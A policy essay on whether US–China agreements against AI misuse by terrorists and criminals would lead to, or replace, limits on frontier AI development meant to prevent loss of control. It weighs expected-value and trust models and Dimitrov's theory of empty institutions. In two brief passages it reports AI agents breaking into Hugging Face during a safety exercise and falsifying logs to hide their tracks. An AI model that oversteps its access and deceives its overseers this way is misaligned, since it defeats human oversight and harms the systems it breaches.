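# AI misuse agreements: a first step toward loss-of-control limits, or a substitute for them

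## Misuse rules, development limits and how one could affect the other

Governments can try to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence by agreeing to rules on its misuse or its development. A *misuse agreement* is an international agreement that aims to keep non-state actors (people or groups not acting for a government, such as terrorist organisations or criminal networks) from using AI for serious harm, for example in a biological or cyber attack. A *development limit* is a rule that restricts how states, or the companies under them, train advanced AI or run it internally. It is meant to prevent *loss of control*, where people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. Misuse agreements are easier to reach, but there is disagreement about whether reaching one would make development limits more or less likely.

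Misuse and loss of control differ in who does the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with contributions from over 100 independent experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, come from the wide use of AI across society. Loss of control is listed under malfunctions, along with ordinary unreliability, because it can happen without anyone intending harm. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A misuse agreement would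 not have covered the break-in because no terrorist was behind it.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommends these categories as an agenda for the two governments and calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opening for early cooperation. That is narrower than the malicious use category in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which includes cyber operations by attackers linked to states. An agreement about non-state actors would leave out those operations, which are the part of the problem where governments would have to restrain themselves.

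### A sample clause of each kind

The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), held in Shanghai with a keynote address by Xi Jinping, contains the beginnings of a misuse agreement. Its tenth point calls on countries to act together against the "abuse and malicious use of AI technologies" by terrorists, extremists and cross-border criminal networks, and to set up global mechanisms for crises and emergencies. The statement is not binding, and it lacks the definition of abuse, the means of verification and the penalties that a treaty would need.

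Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese members of a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from different countries. In it, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests three measures that might fill the gap: common guardrails on what AI models will output about cyber, chemical and biological attacks, an exchange of information about people who have tried to misuse models, and emergency lines between the American and Chinese governments.

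*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty that would limit AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under Article IV, each party promises to conduct no training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. This kind of limit is called a *compute threshold*. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval, before they start, from American and Chinese inspectors on site at the data centre.

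The training limit of 10^24 FLOP is low enough that leading companies in both countries would have to stop making new models of the size they already sell. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A milder development limit could set its threshold above the largest existing models. That would spare current business but still restrict the signatories' next generation of models.

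### Why governments find misuse rules cheaper

Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings essays, writes that cooperation against misuse aims to restrict what third parties can obtain, "not to constrain each other's AI development." Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a terrorist group to have help designing a pathogen, and the group takes no part in the negotiations, where it could object. A government that signs such an agreement gives up little that it wanted to keep. It also gains little by cheating, because a state that let criminals use its models to make a bioweapon would endanger its own population as well as everyone else's.

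A development limit reverses both of these incentives. The signatory gives up models that it expects would bring economic and military advantage, and it gains most from cheating when its rival complies. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their draft therefore requires parties to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025), move it into a declared facility within 120 days and open it to inspection. Verifying compliance becomes a large part of the agreement's burden.

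Misuse rules also have more evidence behind them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a mainly Chinese group of institutes wrote with a Cambridge researcher as co-lead, counts misuse and crime among the most pressing concerns because the harm is already visible. It places loss of control among catastrophic risks whose triggers remain poorly understood and which call for "forward-looking assessment". A minister arguing for misuse rules can point to a fraud case or a hacked hospital, but to limit loss of control, the minister has to ask colleagues to give something up now to guard against something that has not happened.

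Still, a misuse agreement imposes duties on states. Terrorists do not sign treaties, so the states that do must regulate the companies that offer AI and the people who use it. Zheng compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, where export controls and security conventions made governments answerable for enterprises and individuals on their territory. Chan wants both countries to adopt the same guardrails because an attacker would otherwise choose AI from the country with the weaker ones.

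The duties most affect *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall such a model after release, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A serious misuse agreement might therefore have to restrict what companies may publish. The Shanghai statement, by contrast, encourages open-source AI alongside its clause on terrorism. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings essays, likewise wants cooperation to avoid "broad limitations on capability diffusion".

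States give up little under misuse agreements partly because these agreements have low *depth*, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper misuse agreement would require states to give up more, but it would also prevent more misuse, and it would differ less from a mild development limit.

### Stepping stone and substitute as probabilities

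A first agreement is a *stepping stone* if it makes a later development limit more likely, and a *substitute* if it makes one less likely. Both terms compare against what would have happened without the agreement, which nobody can observe. A limit may still follow a substitute or fail to follow a stepping stone.

Let p0 be the chance of a development limit without the misuse agreement, and p1 the chance with it. Let B_m be the benefit of the misuse agreement itself, mainly the attacks that it prevents, and B_L the benefit of a development limit. With the misuse agreement the world can expect B_m + p1 × B_L. Without it the world can expect p0 × B_L. The difference is what the agreement is worth:

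value = B_m + (p1 − p0) × B_L

Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Set B_m at 10, B_L at 100 and p0 at 0.20.

| Chance of a limit with the misuse agreement (p1) | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 + 0.05 × 100 | 15 |
| 0.12 | 10 − 0.08 × 100 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 10 − 0.15 × 100 | −5 |

In the middle row, the misuse agreement is a substitute because it cuts the chance of a limit from 20% to 12%, but governments should still sign it. Signing breaks even at a p1 of 0.10. In general, an agreement is worth signing as long as the chance of a limit falls by less than B_m divided by B_L. A misuse agreement can therefore be worth signing even if it makes development limits somewhat less likely.

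That ratio explains much of why the argument is so heated. Someone who thinks that loss of control could end in human extinction may put B_L at 1,000 rather than 100. The tolerable drop then falls from ten percentage points to one, so almost any substitution would make the agreement do more harm than good. Likewise, a gain of one percentage point would be worth as much as preventing all the attacks that the agreement prevents. Whether the agreement is a substitute or a stepping stone matters most to people with this view, so they need to be clear about which they expect.

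The formula adds the two benefits as if they were separate, but Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to AI development would also reduce misuse. If a limit does arrive, some of B_m would have come with it even without a misuse agreement. The formula also assumes that the limit would be the same with or without a misuse agreement, but such an agreement could change the limit's depth, for example by accustoming governments to loose checks.

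It also leaves out time, and delay can matter as much as the final probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the misuse agreement leaves the chance of a limit at 0.20 but delays the limit by three years, which lowers its value from 100 to 40. The agreement's value is then 10 + 0.20 × 40 − 0.20 × 100 = −2, so it does net harm even though the probability of a limit hasn't changed.

Scher and colleagues give reasons to think that limits would be less useful if adopted late. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap adopted two years later would have to be a ninth as high to block the same models, and inspectors would have to monitor clusters a ninth of the size. Meanwhile, chips spread to more owners, and governments may build secret facilities. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous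 just to run, a cap on training is no longer enough, and controls have to cover everyday use.

These arguments come from people who want a halt soon, and the threefold figure is a historical average that may not hold. Delay could also help, because tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips, which is still at an early stage, could make inspections less intrusive. On balance, the technical argument that waiting makes limits harder to verify seems sound, though nobody has measured how much harder.

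### Why the absence of limits proves little

Estimating p1 − p0 from what followed earlier agreements of the easy kind is subject to what social scientists call a selection problem, because governments do not sign such agreements at random. They may sign them where limits on themselves were already out of reach and rules for third parties were all they could still agree on.

In a hypothetical set of ten dangerous technologies, there are eight for which no major power would ever accept limits on itself, and governments sign rules against misuse instead. For the other two, limits have an even chance, and governments negotiate them directly and succeed once. The misuse rules have no effect on whether limits are adopted, since p0 and p1 are both zero in all eight cases. Yet an observer who counts the results finds no limits among the eight technologies with misuse rules and one among the two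 without, which looks like strong evidence of substitution.

Observers can also give a misuse agreement too much credit for a later development limit. Two governments may sign a misuse agreement just after a bad scare and a development limit some years later. The scare may have led to both, in which case the governments would have agreed to the limit even without the first agreement.

AI in 2026 resembles the eight hopeless cases more than the other two. Scher and colleagues concede that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. The September 2026 summit between the two countries produced plans for an incident line but no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said these limited results may be close to the most that the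 relationship can accommodate. In November, Donald Trump said in a speech that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

This evidence doesn't measure p0, because p0 has to cover years in which opinions may change and because a president's speech is partly a bargaining position. But it does mean that if no development limit appears in the next few years, there would be little reason to blame a misuse agreement signed in the meantime. The case for substitution would be much stronger if records showed that negotiators had been discussing a limit and dropped it once they had the easier agreement.

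A low p0 also caps the damage a misuse agreement can do. The chance of a limit cannot fall below zero, so the loss is at most p0 × B_L. With p0 at 0.02 and the other invented values as before, that is 2 points, against a benefit of 10. The possible loss would exceed the benefit only for someone who puts B_L very high, say at 1,000, which makes the possible loss 20.

### Four views

Supporters of the stepping-stone view hold that work against a common enemy builds trust and procedures that governments can later apply to their own programmes, so that p1 exceeds p0. Their opponents expect the misuse agreement to act as a substitute, because it uses up *diplomatic capital* (the limited time, expertise, goodwill and domestic support that a government has for negotiations) and lets leaders claim that they have dealt with AI. A third camp would negotiate about loss of control now, alongside misuse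 or ahead of it, because it thinks delay would do too much harm. A fourth would stop at misuse. It holds that B_L is close to zero or even negative, since a limit would forfeit the gains from AI or give a rival the lead, so it does not count a fall in p1 as a loss. The camps disagree about whether the checks built for misuse would also work on AI developers, whether a first agreement reduces political support or adds to it, how soon loss of control could become a real danger, and whether the major powers could be brought to accept a development limit worth having.

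## The case that misuse agreements lead to development limits

Most of the stepping-stone view's practical content comes from the Track II dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Each of Kyle Chan's three measures would do more than reduce attacks. To write common guidelines for AI models, officials from both countries would have to agree on which uses are high-risk. To share information on threat actors, their agencies would exchange sample prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour and the actors' likely aims. The emergency channels would also need staff. Chan imagines using them when a group attacks one country and makes the attack look as if it came from the other. He would keep them in use between crises with regular exchanges about new risks.

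Qi Haotian wants cooperation to be "incremental and modular", starting with guardrails that both countries adopt in parallel, limited technical exchanges and joint work on scenarios in unofficial talks. Each step requires the two sides to expose little and lets them test their assumptions about each other. Qi expects this practice to gradually produce "working-level trust, procedure, and even culture", which he thinks an ambitious agreement could hardly create at the outset.

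Zheng Lefeng hopes that understandings between the United States and China will grow into a multilateral framework. His model is the 2024 consensus between their presidents that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. He calls it largely symbolic, but he takes it as evidence that rivals can agree about risks that neither will accept. The two governments would draw similar red lines for AI and then promote them in regional forums and at the United Nations.

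Xiao's September 2026 agenda comes closer to loss of control because its second item, after misuse by non-state actors, is malfunctions of the most capable AI models. She thinks the governments could converge on evaluation methods, pre-release testing and incident reports, with a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She also suggests that emergency contact points could "evolve into more institutionalized crisis communication mechanisms." However, she presents misuse and malfunctions as two areas for the same dialogue, and doesn't claim that progress on the first would lead to progress on the second.

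The Forbes article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) claims that states almost never begin with comprehensive rules for a new technology, but start with narrow risk reduction, "and the architecture grows from there." The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished it without endorsing it. The article's examples are civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, though it doesn't trace how any of them grew. All three regimes make an activity safer without limiting how much of it states may do, so they are better precedents for common safety tests than for a cap on training.

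Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, comes closest to saying outright that a first agreement leads to deeper ones. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, he recommends a working group that begins with information exchanges that require little of either side and "ratchets up into genuine technical and political cooperation." He expects this to lay a foundation for "more ambitious arrangements", though he thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term.

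*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (RAND, 2025) makes the most direct argument about what would happen without early cooperation. During the Cold War, the United States shared permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. RAND partly credits earlier contact between experts for that success. Washington had no such history with China or Pakistan, and this impeded sharing even though circumstances otherwise favoured it. The comparison offers some support for the argument, but it covers only three countries, which differed in many other ways. RAND notes that sharing with Pakistan was also impeded because American officials feared better locks would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

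These arguments rely on four separate mechanisms, and each predicts something different.

### Standing offices and technical staff

A misuse agreement needs people to run it. Once those people have offices, contacts and experience, governments can give them harder work without starting from nothing. If this is right, the offices would take on new subjects and survive quarrels between their governments, and talks about a development limit, if leaders ever wanted one, would start sooner than they would without these offices.

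Cold War crisis communication fits the first prediction. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) traces this communication from the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 to the nuclear risk reduction centres of 1987, which took on cyber crises in 2013. The first expansion took 24 years, and both the hotline and the centres remained channels for communication that set no limits on weapons.

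Talks and crisis lines are harder to maintain when the two countries quarrel. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The following year, when a Chinese balloon flew over the United States, the American defence secretary tried to use an existing crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

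Both countries already have organisations that test advanced models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Shanghai AI Lab, so a misuse agreement would do more to connect experts than to add expertise. That contact could save months in an emergency, which is roughly why Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to have "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. But contact alone would not make either government want to limit development.

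### Shared definitions and tests

Two governments can't limit dangerous AI until they agree on how to recognise it. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would begin with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, adds laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people of varying skill to make dangerous compounds. In both proposals, the countries would share their testing methods but keep sensitive details private. Official talks may also cover testing methods, since US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

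If shared tests are a step toward development limits, laboratories in the two countries should start to get comparable results for the same model, and official documents should start to use the same thresholds. Negotiators could then base a development limit on a test that both sides already trust, for example by forbidding further training of any model that scores above a certain level. Without that groundwork, they would have to settle the scientific and political questions at the same time.

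Some of this convergence is happening without a misuse agreement. The GCSP article reports that South Korean rules, a Chinese standards framework and an American draft bill all set the threshold for the most powerful systems at about 10^26 FLOP. Crossing that threshold triggers extra scrutiny, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training above a threshold a hundred times lower. Two governments can therefore agree on which models deserve attention and still disagree strongly about whether anyone should stop building them.

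The same words can also mean different things. Kimmel notes that when Xi Jinping called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, Xi could have meant protecting users, or protecting China's own technology industry and its national security from foreign threats.

Gene editing offers a more hopeful case. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and brought its ethics rules, at least on paper, close to those of Europe and North America. The Foreign Affairs essay cites the episode as evidence that China will align with standards other countries share. The case does show a government restricting research on its own territory, but the restriction followed a scandal, with no earlier American–Chinese agreement on misuse to build on. It therefore also supports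 the idea that a bad enough scare can lead to limits without such an agreement.

### Domestic groups with a stake in continuing

An agreement could give some domestic groups a reason to want it to last. A company that has already paid for guardrails would want its foreign competitors to pay for them too, and an agency that runs an incident line would want to keep its funding.

None of the essays fully explains this mechanism, though several touch on it. Chan says cooperation will need "internal institutional scaffolding" in each country to support it technically and politically. Kimmel would invite public comment from companies, scientists and safety organisations before the talks, as Washington did in 2026 when planning a trade board with China. Xiao wants regular links between governments and outside experts to close what she calls an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities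 hold much of the knowledge while governments make the decisions.

If these groups matter, they should defend the agreement when a new government takes office and press to extend it. It is less clear that they would press for development limits. A company may accept guardrails on what its models will output because it can go on training larger ones. It would then lobby to spread the guardrails abroad and against a cap on training. This mechanism therefore gives more reason to expect lasting misuse rules than to expect any further limits.

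### A record of kept promises

Game theorists use models of repeated games to explain how trust can grow between rivals. If two governments deal with each other only once and each gains by breaking its promise, both will break their promises. If they expect to deal with each other again, each can punish a breach by ending cooperation. A government then keeps its word as long as the cooperation it would lose is worth more than the gain from cheating.

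Neither government knows how much the other values future cooperation. They can find out by starting with low-stakes agreements, where a breach does little damage and a kept promise gives each side a reason to risk more in the next round. Qi's case for building confidence through "repeated interactions" follows the same reasoning, though he doesn't use the terms of game theory. If this reasoning is right, each agreement will be somewhat more demanding than the last, and progress will stop or reverse after a breach.

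How much a kept promise reveals depends on who else would have kept it. Let q be the chance that a partner is reliable, meaning that it would keep even a costly promise. Let k be the chance that an unreliable partner would keep the particular promise at issue. By Bayes' rule, seeing the promise kept changes the chance that the partner is reliable from q to

q / (q + (1 − q) × k)

With an invented starting value of 30% for q, the results are:

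| What the partner has done | Chance that an unreliable partner keeps each promise (k) | Chance that the partner is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Kept one cheap promise | 95% | 31% |
| Kept ten cheap promises | 95% | 42% |
| Kept one promise of moderate cost | 50% | 46% |
| Kept one costly promise | 20% | 68% |

A government that keeps ten easy promises gives less evidence of its reliability than one that keeps a single promise an unreliable partner would break half the time. Even this comparison overstates the evidence from the ten promises, because the calculation treats them as independent trials. A government with no reason to break the first easy promise probably has no reason to break the tenth.

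This is the main objection to the trust mechanism, and it applies strongly to misuse agreements. Both governments have their own reasons to stop terrorists, so they would do much of what a shallow agreement requires even without signing it.

A government's record of keeping misuse agreements can mislead even if the government isn't dishonest by nature. Suppose it values cooperation over the next decade at 20 points. It won't give that up for the 1 point it could gain by neglecting its duties on misuse, but it might for the 50 points it expects from secretly training a stronger model. If that model gave it a lasting lead, its rival might never get a later chance to punish it.

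Kimmel favours talks but gives some evidence against them. In 2015 the United States and China each promised not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to benefit their own companies. He describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. He adds that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as looking responsible or delaying binding rules.

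Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's former national security adviser, offers the best reply. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, although hardly anyone would defend the opposite position. Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so by agreeing China risked openly differing with a partner. A promise that looks easy to outsiders can therefore be politically difficult to make.

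Kimmel's survey suggests that misuse talks would also be difficult. He asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. Misuse by non-state actors had one of the highest combined scores. Even so, the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair open-source software. The sample is tiny and Kimmel drew it largely from his own contacts, but its members have taken part in such negotiations.

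Sullivan's reply succeeds only in part. China annoyed Russia by making the 2024 statement, but it has sacrificed little to keep it. Its willingness to annoy Russia shows that Beijing valued an understanding with Washington, but doesn't show that Beijing would give up a more capable model.

Even promises that are easy to keep can be useful. War on the Rocks points out that departures from agreed behaviour can give early warning. A government that breaks such an easy promise reveals a great deal, so misuse agreements could help to identify hopeless partners even if they can't identify good ones. But the two governments would need a text to measure behaviour against. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

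Trust would grow faster if the misuse agreement required sacrifices. Chinese developers might have to withhold their most dangerous open-weight models, and American companies might have to report serious misuse, which would mean disclosing their own failures. Keeping such promises would be stronger evidence that a partner is willing to accept limits. But these duties would also make the agreement harder to reach, and the reason for starting with misuse was that agreement would be easier there.

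Michael O'Hanlon, who also contributed to the Brookings essays, doubts that trust can begin with misuse agreements. He supports Chan's recommendations but asks, "will all that really be enough?" Biological laboratories and computers don't require the large, distinctive sites that made other weapons easier to monitor, and he notes that negotiators have never devised a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. He expects measures against misuse to work only if the major powers act with shared purpose, and he ends by calling on China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist.

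On that account, relations have to improve before cooperation on AI can be effective. Xiao partly agrees. She thinks official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence to make progress, and that progress would be easier without new sanctions just before the talks. If so, a successful misuse agreement may mostly be a sign that relations had already improved, and any limit on development that followed might have happened without it.

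### A first step or a boundary

Zheng's stated aim of leaving national AI development alone also shapes how he wants the agreement to grow. He would add countries and UN bodies, but he never proposes limits on what China or the United States may build. Read literally, his proposal treats the exclusion of national programmes as a boundary that allows cooperation to spread.

Other supporters of early cooperation also favor limited measures. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan), an interview from before the May 2026 summit, Chan described his guidelines as nonbinding and said that his plan required no "compromise on national interests." He thought neither country was likely to accept binding limits on military AI. The Foreign Affairs essay says that reducing risk "does not mean slowing down innovation", and Singer calls a grand bargain to ease AI competition "neither realistic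 nor desirable." *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for a modest exchange of technical practices and opposes an arms-control-style deal.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, suggests going a little further and extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. His proposal appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. This extension would restrict how governments themselves use AI, but not which AI systems they train.

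| Author | What early cooperation should lead to | Position on limits |
|---|---|---|
| Kimmel | "More ambitious arrangements" | Leaves room for them, but thinks treaties unlikely soon |
| Sullivan | Something "similar in ambition" to nuclear arms control | Leaves room for them without naming any |
| GCSP article | Compatible rules on testing, thresholds and incident reports | Wants rules only for extreme risks |
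| RAND | The ability to cooperate later if Washington chooses | Takes no position |
| Xiao | Crisis mechanisms and fewer misunderstandings | Proposes none |
| Qi | Working-level trust and procedure | Opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities |
| Zheng | Similar rules in more countries | Sets them outside the aim |
| Chan | Fewer attacks and fewer misread crises | Expects neither side to accept binding military limits |

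None of these authors claims that development limits will follow. Kimmel and Sullivan raise the possibility of something deeper, while most of the others promise safer competition or better relations. The stepping-stone view is therefore an inference from their arguments, and its supporters have to supply the final step themselves.

The reassurances could be tactical. A diplomat who hoped for limits in ten years would have good reason not to mention them today, especially to governments that suspect safety talks are meant to hold them back. But if leaders win support for a misuse agreement by promising, even insincerely, that it will never constrain their own programmes, anyone who later proposes a limit will have to explain why that promise no longer holds. An agreement that also gave a permanent working group the task of studying malfunctions, as Xiao's agenda would allow, would at least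 bring loss of control to the same officials' attention.

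## The case that misuse agreements replace development limits

No author seems to make the full argument that an agreement against AI misuse would make development limits less likely, though several come close. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, wants governments to move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments, but she mainly criticises international AI summits. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) says harmonised safety policies might create false confidence, but it also argues for starting to coordinate now. After Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Semafor reported that some sceptics thought talks with China about AI could backfire.

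Some people who fear human extinction from AI still support early agreements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours agreements that coordinate countries around shared interests such as keeping dangerous AI from spreading. It also favours agreements that "preserve optionality" for later monitoring, which suggests some concern that a badly designed first step could prevent later ones.

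The four mechanisms below are therefore a reconstruction of the substitution view. The most developed part of it comes from research on environmental treaties.

### Negotiators and summit time

Few officials understand both AI and diplomacy, and presidents can discuss only so many subjects when they meet. If misuse talks occupy these people, they have less time to work on limits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the United States nor China has a settled way to bring together technical evaluation, national security, industrial policy and diplomacy on AI. Kimmel adds that both are still recruiting experts to work with AI companies on policy. MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the make-up of the delegations for the failure of official talks in Geneva in 2024, and want senior officials to attend with technical experts.

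This mechanism would gain support if records showed that officials had set aside a proposal for limits because they needed the staff for misuse talks. It would look wrong if the teams grew and the same people went on to work on loss of control.

How much misuse talks take away from work on limits depends on what the negotiators would have done otherwise. Suppose a government has ten officials working on AI diplomacy and assigns six of them to misuse. If five of the six would have worked on chip exports and one on limits, the talks take only one official away from limits. Even that may be an overestimate, since the American president openly opposes limits. And if the talks persuade the government to hire three more specialists, a later negotiation on limits would start with a larger team.

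There is some evidence that capacity grows with use. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua helped prepare the Geneva meeting. But those talks didn't sustain the official dialogue, which the two governments had still not resumed shortly before the May 2026 summit. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* draws a similar lesson from the International Health Regulations, the global rules on disease outbreaks. Countries' capacity to carry out those rules still lags behind their formal commitments, so the paper recommends starting early to build "institutional muscle".

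Trump and Xi Jinping also had more summit time than usual in 2026. Before their third meeting of the year, in November, The Straits Times reported that a fourth was expected in December. AI shared the agenda with tariffs, farm purchases and investment, but a misuse agreement would probably have taken time from one of those subjects before it took any from development limits, which neither leader was proposing. The shortage of experts would matter more in a crisis, if governments suddenly wanted limits while those experts were busy running a misuse agreement.

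### A claim that the danger is being handled

A leader facing calls for development limits could point to a misuse agreement and claim to have acted. The claim would be misleading, but many voters may not distinguish the risk of a terrorist using a powerful model from the risk of humans losing control of one.

If misuse agreements replace development limits in this way, leaders who reject limits are likely to cite the agreement as a reason, especially if they were more open to limits before signing it. The agreement is not replacing limits if leaders reject them for unrelated reasons or cite the agreement as a reason to adopt them.

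Leaders advertise their AI agreements. After the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the understanding on human involvement in military decisions among the trip's major achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But he didn't present it as a reason to avoid limits on development. He wanted American companies to keep their lead over China's, and he said the understanding had no bearing on that competition.

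Trump objects that new rules would endanger American leadership and destroy the technology's potential. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A president who says this openly has little need to use a misuse agreement as an excuse for not limiting development. This use of agreements is more likely to matter under a later government that feels it must respond to public fear and wants an easy way to do it.

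### Public pressure after a visible success

Even if leaders make no misleading claims, people may relax after a success. Campaigners may struggle to raise money, journalists may move on and legislators may turn to problems that seem more urgent. Researchers have tested similar effects in experiments on climate policy.

Evidence would favor this mechanism only if public support for development limits fell more after a misuse agreement than it would have without one. Steady or rising support would count against the mechanism, unless something else, such as a new AI accident, had kept people worried.

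The events of 2026 are only a rough test because the two governments had not signed a full misuse agreement. In September, they announced a dialogue on AI and an *incident channel*, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. ABC News reports that public concern had been growing before then. One researcher at the AI company Anthropic had resigned in protest, and another had estimated a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade.

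Calls for limits continued after the November summit. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. According to VOA, US Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development. But the views of a technology executive and a member of Congress are weak evidence of wider public opinion, and concern might have been greater if the two presidents hadn't met.

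A visible agreement could also draw attention to AI risk. A danger that two rival presidents discuss at a summit is harder to dismiss as science fiction. Analysts told ABC News that modest steps could lead to deeper diplomatic ties as AI use spreads. Much would depend on whether leaders presented the agreement as a solution or as a first step.

### A mandate limited to outsiders

A body running a misuse agreement would have a founding text about terrorists and criminals. If a delegate raised a dangerous training run at an American or Chinese company, the others could reply that it was outside the body's mandate. The body would also hire specialists in terrorism and cybercrime, who might have little interest in whether developers can control their own systems.

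Minutes showing that delegates used the mandate to keep loss of control off the agenda would be good evidence for this mechanism. If the agenda widened without a new agreement, that would be good evidence against it.

So far the agenda of the US–China talks has widened. In May 2026 Bessent said the two governments would develop best practices to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as Semafor reported. By September they were describing the subject of their new dialogue as the "risks and benefits" of AI, in nearly identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Bessent also expected them to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command.

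Others also raised loss of control, despite the narrow focus in May. *China, US launch AI dialogue* summarises an article in which Chinese authors warn that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial emergencies. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, has urged the two governments to discuss the risk.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Bessent's description in May was a remark on television, and a treaty would be much harder to reinterpret. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July may also have forced the change. If so, the agenda might have widened further if the talks hadn't started with misuse.

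The international AI summits also changed direction. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, concentrated on the safety of the most advanced AI. Organisers meant the 2025 Paris summit to continue that work, but RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a turn to "boosterism". An early agenda doesn't always bind later meetings. This weakens the argument that a misuse mandate would keep loss of control off the agenda, but it also weakens the stepping-stone view, because the summits moved away from safety.

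### Dimitrov's theory of empty institutions

Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, has the best-developed theory of how one agreement can prevent another. He set it out in the journal *International Studies Review* in 2020 and explains it in The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021). His theory concerns *empty institutions*, which are agreements or organisations that appear to make policy but that states deliberately created without the ability to do so. According to Dimitrov, governments use them to hide that negotiations failed and to make inaction look legitimate. If the talks had collapsed, the public would know and campaigners would keep pressing for a real agreement.

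An institution is empty when it contains no policy to comply with. Weak enforcement alone doesn't make it empty. Dimitrov points out that very few treaties punish states for breaking them, yet most states comply with most of the environmental treaties they join.

His main example is the United Nations Forum on Forests. Governments spent the 1990s negotiating over a binding treaty to protect forests. Canada and the European Union wanted one, while the United States and Brazil led the opposition. As the talks were failing, the United States proposed a permanent forum for nonbinding discussions. The others disliked the idea but eventually accepted it. Dimitrov watched delegates negotiate the mandate word by word so that the forum could not write forest policy, carry it out or pay anyone else to do so. There was still no binding treaty on deforestation when he gave the interview in 2021.

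His other example is the 2009 Copenhagen Accord on climate change. The conference brought together 119 heads of state and government, but Dimitrov says states had agreed beforehand not to accept binding obligations. He thinks the accord's grand title helped persuade the public that the states had achieved something.

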